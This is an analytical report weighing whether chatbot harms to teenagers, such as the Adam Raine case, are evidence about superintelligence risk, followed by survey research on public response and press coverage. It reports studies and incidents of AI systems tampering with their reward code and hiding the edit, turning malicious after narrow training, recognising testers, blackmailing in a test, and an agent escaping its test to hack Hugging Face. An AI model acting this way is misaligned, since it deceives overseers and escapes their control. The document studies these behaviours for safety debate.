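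## Whether a chatbot's failures tell us anything about superintelligence

By late 2026, companies had made dangerous replies rarer but had not eliminated them. The argument moves from this record to the future in Premise 4, which is that companies will build far more capable systems by the same methods and that their failures may be irreversible. Many people who accept that chatbots have hurt teenagers reject this step, including some who take the risk of extinction seriously.

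### The sceptics' case

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating a chatbot's failures as evidence about superintelligence. They expect AI to change society profoundly, as electricity did, but gradually and under human control. They count a chatbot's toxic reply as misalignment because nobody intended it. They call such cases "everyday" and treat catastrophic misalignment separately, because an AI can cause a catastrophe only if people have let it make consequential decisions. They argue that it would have to prove reliable in less important work long before then.

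"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. The paper argues that if the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never be used for anything important.

Adam Raine's case is a problem for this argument. OpenAI released GPT-4o to hundreds of millions of people after testing it on self-harm almost entirely with single questions, according to the family's lawyers. Nobody decided that a homework helper should counsel a suicidal boy, so nobody asked for proof that it could. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the operator of a power station tests software much more carefully than a family does. That is probably true, but many roles fall between helping with homework and running a power station, and an AI can end up in them without anyone deciding that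 it should.

Their stronger argument is that safety may not require alignment. They write in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A bank doesn't have to know that every clerk is honest if no clerk can move a large sum alone, and similar limits could contain a badly behaved AI. On this view, someone can accept that OpenAI never properly aligned GPT-4o and still deny that this is evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

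AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control is sufficient. The usual objection to that claim, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe themselves, is that a superintelligence would hide its aims and defeat any attempt to detect them. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help catch it. The teen cases can't settle this disagreement, because nothing in them suggests that a chatbot tried to get around a control.

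Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance, in early 2025, of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved the question. If the comparison is fair, the teen cases matter to the extent that they help show whether the risk of catastrophic misalignment is real.

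In the newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe companion chatbots and "AI psychosis" as social effects, which arise when people interact with a technology and that no one could have predicted from the technology alone. They give cars and social media as earlier examples. If they are right, we can learn more from the deaths about the next consumer product than about a superintelligence.

Jakub Kraus is more worried about extinction and thinks even a small chance of it is arguably too high. But in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finds their case unproven. He mentions chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts only as a reason to doubt that today's models can help much with alignment research, and he thinks it is hard to rule out that slightly better models could.

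Kraus's main objection to premise 4 is that he sees no clear reason to expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a divide, after which lessons from the weaker AIs would stop applying. If capabilities instead rise in small steps, engineers can use each generation of models to make the next one safer, learning from faults such as sycophancy. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training to evolution, but Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, try some clever test cases and make changes.

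### What the chatbots did not do

After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, the newsletter jasmi.news asked whether this was the doom that people had been warned about. It quoted Paul Christiano, who pioneered the alignment of language models at OpenAI. He calls an AI aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In this sense, a misaligned AI has aims of its own. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a user is a poor example, because it is often trying too hard to give the user what he seems to want.

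Alignment researchers draw a similar line between sycophancy and scheming, which means deliberately hiding one's aims from overseers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that scheming requires concealment and goals that stay the same from one situation to the next, while sycophancy requires neither. A sycophantic chatbot can praise one user's conspiracy theory and then another user's opposite theory. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, cites teen suicides when he argues for regulating AI companies.

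The chatbots in the teen cases did not seek money, computing power or access to other systems. They also did not resist correction, and OpenAI faced only technical and commercial obstacles when it withdrew the April 2025 update. Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that "we're not yet observing a mature, consistent, strategic preference" for feeding delusions. The "yet" reflects their forecast that more capable models will pursue their odd tendencies strategically. The chatbot cases are evidence that the odd tendencies exist, but they don't show that models will come to pursue them strategically.

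Sycophantic chatbots also mostly harm people by yielding to wishes that endanger them, whereas the superintelligence in Soares's forecast would override everyone's wishes. Soares can fairly object that the Raines allege more than yielding, because they say ChatGPT talked their son out of confiding in his family. If a jury accepts their account, ChatGPT will look more like it was steering him, though only within a single relationship.

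The teen cases more closely resemble a gradual loss of control, in which people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are cheap and pleasant to deal with, until those decisions became very hard to take back. No system would have to plan this. A chatbot that gradually replaces a boy's parents as his confidant is a small example. But Soares and Miller predict that companies will build something they cannot steer, and their argument does not rest on gradual dependence.

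### What carries over

Developers train chatbots by rewarding something they can measure in place of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares say this produces "brittle proxies" for the intended goal, and a small experiment illustrates the point. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model on greatest common divisor problems, such as finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 18. In each example, the user offered a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The examples fit the rule "confirm what the user says" as well as "confirm what is true," and the model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones.

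Models can also pick up such habits from data that looks harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines training on pairs of answers, usually written by other models, with one marked as better. If the model that wrote the "better" answers is more sycophantic than the one that wrote the "worse" answers, the trained model can become more sycophantic, even when the answers have nothing to do with flattery. The experiments used only small models and measured sycophancy only on multiple-choice factual questions. Still, the result shows how a developer could inspect every example and miss the problem.

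Developers of a superintelligence will probably have to rely on measurable stand-ins too, and they may discover some of its faults only after release, as OpenAI did with the April update. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that strange, high-pressure situations reveal most about an AI, because its behaviour there differs from what developers wanted. A months-long conversation with a despairing teenager is such a situation for a chatbot, but OpenAI could have tested for it in advance. The failure is weaker evidence about situations nobody could have imagined, which are the ones Soares fears.

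"The same methods" is also only partly accurate. OpenAI blamed the problems with its April update on a reward for users' approval. Developers train today's most capable agents largely on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code runs. That reward removes the incentive to please anyone but creates an incentive to pass the check by any available means.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They say that training towards one objective over a long period is notorious for producing misalignment, and cite a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect agents trained this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agent incidents of 2026 are relevant to that prediction, but the teen cases are not, because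 nobody trained those chatbots to complete long tasks.

### How much the evidence should move anyone

Bayes' rule makes it possible to separate the strength of the evidence from the strength of the reader's prior opinion. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that companies using today's methods could not control a superintelligence. Her odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. She then learns that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users sometimes gives a suicidal teenager a dangerous reply. She thinks this had a 95% chance of happening if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, since almost any product that large fails sometimes. Her new odds are

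0.25 × 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 0.30

which is a probability of about 23%. The news has hardly changed her mind.

Now suppose she learns, more specifically, that the behaviour continued despite a serious attempt to fix it. She gives this an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Her odds become 0.25 × 0.80 / 0.30, or about 0.67, so her probability doubles from 20% to 40%.

The table adds a third description of the evidence. All the numbers are invented.

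| What she learns | Chance if companies could not control a superintelligence | Chance if they could | Her estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very widely used chatbot sometimes gives dangerous replies | 0.95 | 0.80 | 23% |
| The behaviour continued largely unchanged through a serious repair | 0.80 | 0.30 | 40% |
| A serious repair cut the behaviour by more than half but did not end it | 0.70 | 0.75 | 19% |

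The choice of description matters so much because each one draws on different facts from the same history. Miller's question about what hope anyone has of controlling a smarter AI relies mostly on the first row. In August 2025, after flattery had kept coming back for four months, the facts available to Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to the second row, though even then OpenAI was reporting a large reduction. The third row is closest to the record since then. It barely changes her estimate, because both the sceptics and Yudkowsky and Soares expected it.

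She should use the most detailed description that she knows to be true, rather than the row she likes best. By late 2026, that description includes the successful repairs, so an advocate who still argues from the failed repairs of spring 2025 is leaving out evidence.

It would also be a mistake to count every case separately, because the 33 suits over ChatGPT largely concern the same product. Once she knows that it can fail a vulnerable user, another failure is likely whether or not companies could control a superintelligence. She therefore learns much more from further suits about how many people were hurt than about future systems. If she multiplied her odds by 0.95/0.80 for each suit, she would end up almost 99% certain that companies could not control a superintelligence.

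Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the starting figure of 20%. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a good reason to distrust the last column, but a weaker objection to comparing the rows, since someone with no prior estimate can still ask whether the evidence is more likely under one theory than the other.

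None of the three rows concerns irreversibility, the second half of premise 4. Someone could become certain that companies cannot fully control their models and still think people would survive the failures and learn from them.

### Whether one bad habit leads to others

The teen cases would be much stronger evidence if sycophancy tended to grow into something worse. Carson Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded progressively worse conduct. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it access to a mock-up of the code that calculated its reward, which it had not seen in training.

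The model rewrote the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also changed the tests that might have exposed the edit. A comparison model without the special training never tampered in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 cases expected at the trained model's rate. So the bad conduct spread beyond the early tasks. Training the model not to misbehave on those tasks reduced the tampering but did not end it.

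In the final test, the model falsified its reward about once in 730 trials. Its training had started with flattery, but by then it had also learned to falsify a checklist, which is much closer to falsifying a reward. The experiment shows that rewarding a series of small cheats can lead to a larger one, but not that a chatbot that flatters teenagers will progress to sabotage.

Another line of research has produced larger effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on thousands of coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using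 6,000 questions per field. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues found a plausible mechanism inside the network. In learning to predict text, a model learns to write in the voices of many characters, including villains. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to write as a villain, because villains are more likely to give such advice, and it picks up their other habits too. The researchers could produce or suppress the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening an internal pattern associated with toxic characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models, reaching misalignment rates of up to 62%. They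 traced the patterns to web pages with recurring stories of villainy and domination.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that a narrow fault in training can have broad, unwelcome effects. If it applied to commercial chatbots, a bad reply to a teenager might be a symptom of a broader problem with the model.

There are good reasons to think that a chatbot's failures usually aren't evidence about superintelligence. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained their models on bad answers, and misalignment appeared only when somewhere between a quarter and three quarters of the examples were bad. It was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code lowered the misaligned model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5%. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to remove.

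In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt complains that experimenters create the alarming behaviour they report. The film says a model that blackmailed a fictional employee in an Anthropic test "learned to do that on its own", when the researchers had gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result. The teen cases don't have this defect, since no researcher arranged them. But they also lack an experiment's comparison model, which shows which part of the training caused the behaviour.

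One of the OpenAI results is unusually close to the harm in the Raine case. The company had made a version of GPT-4o for internal use that had no safety training and tried to answer every request. Wang and colleagues discovered that it sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Nobody had known this, and the researchers suspected it was an unintended result of training the model to be helpful no matter what. On the full set of questions, though, only 7% of its answers were misaligned, all in a few narrow areas, and they showed no general malice.

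That result supports Soares in that training for helpfulness apparently produced a harmful behaviour that the developers neither wanted nor expected. It also supports the sceptics, because the behaviour stayed narrow, so a model that encourages suicide need not be hostile or dangerous in other ways. A direct comparison with Adam Raine's case is uncertain because the version he used had received safety training.

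Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is less uniform than the name implies, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "broad (yet uneven)". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict much of the unevenness in advance. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the bad training examples in the original model's internal representation. In twelve combinations of model and data, the closer a question was, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Keeping the content of the training examples but changing their format, for instance by turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

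Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that the model turns into a villain. When they told a model to play an evil character, its answers were not worse on questions near the training data, though they would be expected to be if training had the same effect as playing a villain. Another AI scored the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with a human's, so the exact correlation should be treated with some caution. If Li and colleagues are broadly right, a chatbot that has learned to validate despair is most likely to misbehave in similar conversations, and a request to manage a factory is very different from those.

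Two studies from 2026 test sycophancy directly, and their results conflict. Baek and colleagues trained several open models on sycophantic answers, then checked whether the models had become more willing to lie, help with harmful requests or express alarming views about power. Every measure rose by less than five percentage points. On this evidence, a model can become more sycophantic without becoming much worse in other respects.

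As a side effect of the same training, three of the four sycophantic models became significantly better at telling text in the style of AI researchers from ordinary users' text. Baek and colleagues had taught the models to add a particular kind of note to their code when the models were being tested. A model that recognizes its testers may behave differently for them, which would make a good test score less reassuring.

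Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that bad behaviour spread much more beyond what was trained. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the same field as the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), sycophancy training shifted the other behaviours by an average of 0.33, while models trained on good answers to the same kinds of prompts hardly changed.

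Part of the disagreement comes from the scale. A shift of 0.33 is a rise of 33 percentage points for a behaviour that never occurred before, but only 13 points for one that already occurred 60% of the time. Deception, which rose most consistently in this study, started at 46% to 70%. Some of the tests also compare answers with known facts, so a model that had become careless about the truth but not malicious would still score badly. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and the two teams also used different models and training examples.

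The shift varied widely by model. Averaged over all thirteen datasets, it was 0.565 for one model from the French company Mistral and only 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest models. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the 0.001 result arose because their training method did not reach much of that model's unusual network, so it may not be evidence that newer models resist the effect. They also ran each combination only once.

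Sycophancy sometimes brings other faults with it, and how often seems to depend on the model, the examples and the measurements. This makes the teen cases slightly stronger evidence. A company that finds its chatbot flattering vulnerable users has reason to check for other problems, but it can't assume they exist.

### The agents of 2026

Tegmark's example of losing control was an OpenAI agent that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels presents the hack as the moment when a theoretical worry became real. He draws on an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell believes that AI has now crossed a threshold beyond which it can achieve its objectives, whatever they are, even if people want something else.

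This incident is better evidence for premise 4 than anything in the teen cases. The agent pursued an objective through many steps and gained access that nobody had given it, without a vulnerable user asking for the wrong thing. The incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that agents trained hard towards a single objective would be ineffective. And because the controls failed, it counts against their confidence that control without alignment is easy.

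Someone who saw a 20% chance that companies cannot control a superintelligence, and who thought such a breakout twice as likely if they cannot, would move to 33%. This ratio is also invented, and a sceptic could argue for a lower one. The agent may have been pursuing exactly the objective its developers gave it, by means they had failed to rule out. If so, the incident is more a sign of poor containment than of strange drives in the AI, and stronger containment would help. People could also still investigate the incident and decide what to do next, so it falls well short of the world Russell describes, where "we no longer have a say in what happens".

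Unlike the agent incidents, the teen cases show how quickly a company can correct a fault once it is trying. OpenAI has spent more than a year repairing the same fault in public, under pressure from courts and journalists, and outsiders can compare the results. The agent incidents are too recent for that, but they do show what a capable system can do when its limits fail. An advocate who wants to argue from experience needs both kinds of evidence, and the evidence on correcting faults is more encouraging than Soares's argument requires.

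Neither kind of incident can show that a future failure will be irreversible. Russell says the head of one AI company told him that governments will act only after a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and that this would be the best case because the alternative is a larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. That best case depends on serious but survivable failures coming first. Kraus thinks they may well come first. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come from a system unlike any that people have been able to test.

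## What surveys and experiments show about the public's response

Weak evidence can persuade people, so the public's response to the teen cases doesn't show what those cases prove. Researchers have asked whether harms to young people worry the public, whether that worry leads anyone to act, and whether it makes people believe that superintelligence is dangerous. These questions are easy to confuse. The argument depends on people moving from a chatbot's failures to a belief about superintelligence, but nearly all of the research measures worry or willingness to act.

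### Worry about children and chatbots

Many parents were already uneasy before the Raines sued. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of parents worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI and 69% about a romantic relationship with one. Across all respondents, slightly more were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) than on jobs (57%).

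Those questions were about attachment rather than suicide. A father can dislike the idea of his daughter having a chatbot boyfriend for much the same reasons he would dislike an unsuitable human one, without thinking that anyone has lost control of the chatbot.

Despite their worry about AI, people put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when Seismic asked them to rank important problems. In the same survey, 42% thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do. People who distrust the developers are probably more receptive when advocates argue that companies are reckless than when they argue that nobody can steer neural networks.

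### What Americans say would move them to act

On 20 and 21 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling, keeping in mind actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

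This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, each message gets

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

If a message appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 500 times, it would score 0.2. This method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because respondents have to choose. When people rate messages one at a time, many call nearly all of them important.

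Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores of any theme, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

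Focus groups help explain the ranking. Participants repeatedly cited Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst that could happen. They cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the top score for jobs may overstate how many people would write to a politician about jobs.

One of the mental health messages, in which the speaker's AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real", did so badly that it lowered the theme's average from zero to a negative number. Yudkowsky and Soares built their supplement mainly around adults whom chatbots had drawn into delusions, and this result is weak evidence that such stories may not move the public as the deaths of children do. The message was only one sentence, though, and a better-written one might have done well.

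Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance had little effect on the individual scores. But three messages are a small sample of everything a campaigner could write about extinction, and surveying more people would not fix that.

MaxDiff also measures only relative strength. Every answer adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores must average about zero. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages must still call one of every four the least compelling, and someone who would never sign must still pick a most compelling one. The test therefore shows that existential risk is a weaker appeal than the alternatives, but not that it is "ineffective", as Trippenbach and colleagues call it. Their respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and people overestimate how likely they are to act.

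The abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". In the paper's breakdown, it was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most groups, but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They count themselves among people "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", so they had no obvious wish to see extinction messages fail. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to start with everyday harms.

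### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, in April 2023 after news of a Belgian man's death, in October 2024 when Garcia sued over her son's death, and in August 2025 when the Raines sued. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with the third peak. Events that mattered greatly to AI safety advocates, such as the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, had little visible effect on searches.

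The rise in August 2025 fits the idea that a child's death can make people think about regulation. But the two earlier peaks brought no such rise, and one of them followed the death of a 14-year-old. Reuters also reported on Meta's rules for romantic conversations with children in August 2025, and the charts can't separate that story's effect from the lawsuit's. Google scales its charts to the busiest point, so a line that looks flat beside a huge spike can still represent substantial interest. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilization.

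Searches for "AI extinction" also rose in August 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the suicide stories. If they are right, some people may have made the connection that Soares and Miller want them to make. But the paper dates the extinction peak to mid-August, before the Raines sued on 26 August. Even if the peaks had coincided, that would not show that people made the connection, because the same news coverage could have mentioned both subjects, or different people could have made the two kinds of search.

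### A British trial with a real petition

Waging Nonviolence's *the data center fight is going global* (2026) describes a larger test by Social Change Lab, a British organization that researches protest movements. The lab registered its plan in advance, randomized 3,467 British adults, and published the results in March 2026. It tested 11 arguments about AI, on subjects such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Environmental damage ranked first and extinction last.

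On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, relationship harms 38 and extinction 14. A large gap on the index may reflect a much smaller gap in what people would do, because a score of 100 cannot mean that everyone who read about environmental damage was ready to act.

None of the 11 arguments was about chatbots harming children. Relationship harms came closest, but their score of 38 is a poor predictor of how people would respond to a teenager's death, because an adult who relies on a chatbot for company may seem sad, or even harmless. The lab did see anger about child safety surge in participants' written answers during the week of a scandal over Grok, which people had used to make fake nude images. This suggests an argument about children might have scored well, but the trial did not measure that.

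By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a prediction, though signing takes almost no effort. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show which arguments led people to sign. People can also want AI regulated without thinking about superintelligence.

If the lab divided its participants equally, about 315 people read each argument. A difference of less than about seven percentage points in signing rates could then easily be due to chance, so the order in the middle of the ranking is unreliable. The gap between top and bottom is easier to trust, especially as extinction also came last in Seismic's study, which used a very different method. The two studies' results for jobs differ, which may be due to the country, the wording or the lab's inclusion of environmental messages,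 which Seismic did not test.

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This correlation may exist because people who were already inclined to protest get angry more easily.

Another result from the same lab shows why worry, action and belief should be measured separately. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that autonomous weapons did more than any other issue to make people see AI as threatening, while environmental damage did most to make them willing to act. An advocate who picks a message because it frightens people may therefore pick one that doesn't move them to act.

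In its proposal for this research on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, the lab named the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund among its supporters over the previous year. The list covers the lab's work in general, not this trial specifically. The Climate Emergency Fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organizing around data centres and AI, so it has a stake in the finding that environmental arguments work best. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how far any such interest could shape the analysis. The finding is also consistent with a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant.

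### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of AI safety advocates often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

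The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. Even people who had just read about existential threats were still much more concerned about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

So advocates who warn of extinction probably aren't making the public care less about children. People can worry about both, but news coverage and legislative time are limited, and the experiments cannot rule out that extinction warnings could draw these away from harms to children. Hoes and Gilardi also published in April 2025, before the Raines sued, and the harms they tested did not include chatbot harms to teenagers.

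Soares and Miller need an effect in the opposite direction, where a present harm changes what people believe about the future. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that people readily distinguish abstract scenarios from tangible problems. That is a slight reason to doubt the effect, since people alarmed by a chatbot may not become more worried about future AI.

### How many people already fear a loss of control

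Trippenbach and colleagues write that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. They cite several polls, including Seismic's own. Yet some campaigners cite Seismic for the claim that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. Seismic ran its five-country survey in June 2025, and a single survey cannot show a two-year fall. The 67% must come from an earlier survey, and differences in the question, the countries or the possible answers could easily explain a gap that large. Unless someone can show that similar people were asked the same question both times, the supposed halving is not a good reason to think that warnings about superintelligence have backfired.

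By autumn 2026, concern about AI was widespread. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings about the technology. Comparing the 73% with Seismic's 60% does not show that concern rose, because the questions differed. The 73% also does not show what caused the concern, since Americans had by then read about job losses, cyberattacks and rogue agents as well as a year of lawsuits over harm to teenagers.

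People can also be concerned about something they don't expect to happen, as when they insure their houses against fire. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. This is compatible with most people being concerned about those risks.

The public may also mean something different from Soares by "loss of control." In Seismic's focus groups, technically minded city dwellers talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control. Their quoted comments are about exploited workers and rich "tech bros" who care only about money. Someone with those concerns could tell a pollster that she fears losing control to AI without having imagined an AI that resists its makers.

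### From chatbots to superintelligence

No published experiment appears to have tested whether news of chatbots harming teenagers makes people more likely to believe that humans could lose control of AI. Advocates who use these stories to warn about superintelligence assume that it does.

The closest thing to a test came in the summer of 2026, when the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious expected to win people's trust by starting with problems they already cared about, and then to use that trust to introduce catastrophic risks. The advocates' argument follows a similar order, and the finished message includes harm to children among its present problems.

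In July, Engagious supported the claim about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced their warnings with an account of the OpenAI agent that escaped its test and hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect". Future risks that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

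If the comparison is sound, an example of an AI getting past its limits made catastrophe believable to conservatives, and present harms did not. That would be a reasonable response, since the hack is better evidence of that danger than the present harms are. But the comparison is weak, because Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and had no comparison group. It also did not test the teen cases separately from the other present problems. The firm does not name the client that paid for the work.

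Participants in the July round supported all six policies Engagious asked about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general. People can therefore support measures aimed at dangerous AI without accepting the argument about superintelligence.

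Survey data show that worries about AI tend to go together. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people who strongly agreed that AI spreads false information had a 55.8% probability of fearing that it is uncontrollable. Strong concern about control was about twice as likely among people who thought regulation too lax (59.8%) as among those who thought it appropriate (28.7%). Concern about present harms may lead people to worry about future ones, but it is just as possible that some people distrust new technology in general and agree with every worry listed. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish these explanations.

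Other researchers have measured beliefs before and after an intervention, but not after news about teenagers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines how human-like wording about AI affects views on loss of human control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers people who heard the argument about extinction directly, at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. In a smaller study of 500 Americans and Dutch people, reported in *Paper Summary*, between 26% and 64% of participants gave a higher estimate of the risk after seeing a media item about it. The study counted any rise, however small, as an effect, so these figures probably include some people who merely wavered.

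The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the Raine case, the Hugging Face hack, or something unrelated to AI, then ask how likely it is that people will lose control of AI. Another group should read about the Raine case along with Soares's explanation of why it matters, because advocates explain the connection to their audience. Asking everyone again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

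If 60% of the comparison group were concerned about loss of control, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. Four such groups would total about 6,000 people, well under the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

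## How journalists, lawmakers and other campaigners responded

Soares's argument appeared in a national newspaper within two weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. Eight days later, at a Senate hearing on chatbots and children, senators and the parents explained the same deaths very differently.

### The press

Dan Milmo reported the argument in the Guardian on 8 September 2025, opening with Soares's view that the effect of chatbots on mental health is a "warning" about superintelligence. But the print headline, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025), did not mention superintelligence. Health Tech World reported the same remarks and mentioned both the deaths and the existential risk in its headline. Both outlets attributed the link between the two to Soares.

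Matteo Wong had written a longer article for the Atlantic that August, before the Raines sued. He doubted that AI products were any closer to ending the world but thought they had already, "in a sense, gone rogue", because chatbots seemed to be driving some users into psychosis. He quoted Stuart Russell making nearly the same point as Miller, that if companies can't prove weak systems are safe, they can't expect stronger ones to be. He also quoted Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, who thinks a chatbot can do harm because it is a flawed tool.

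Wong took the warnings seriously because a tiny number of people are shaping the technology with little public oversight. That worried Wong more than Soares's concern that companies cannot control their models. A reader can accept Wong's point without having a view on superintelligence.

A year later Wong was more alarmed, this time by agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other companies. Wong's *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* (2026), also in the Atlantic, does not mention chatbots that harm vulnerable users.

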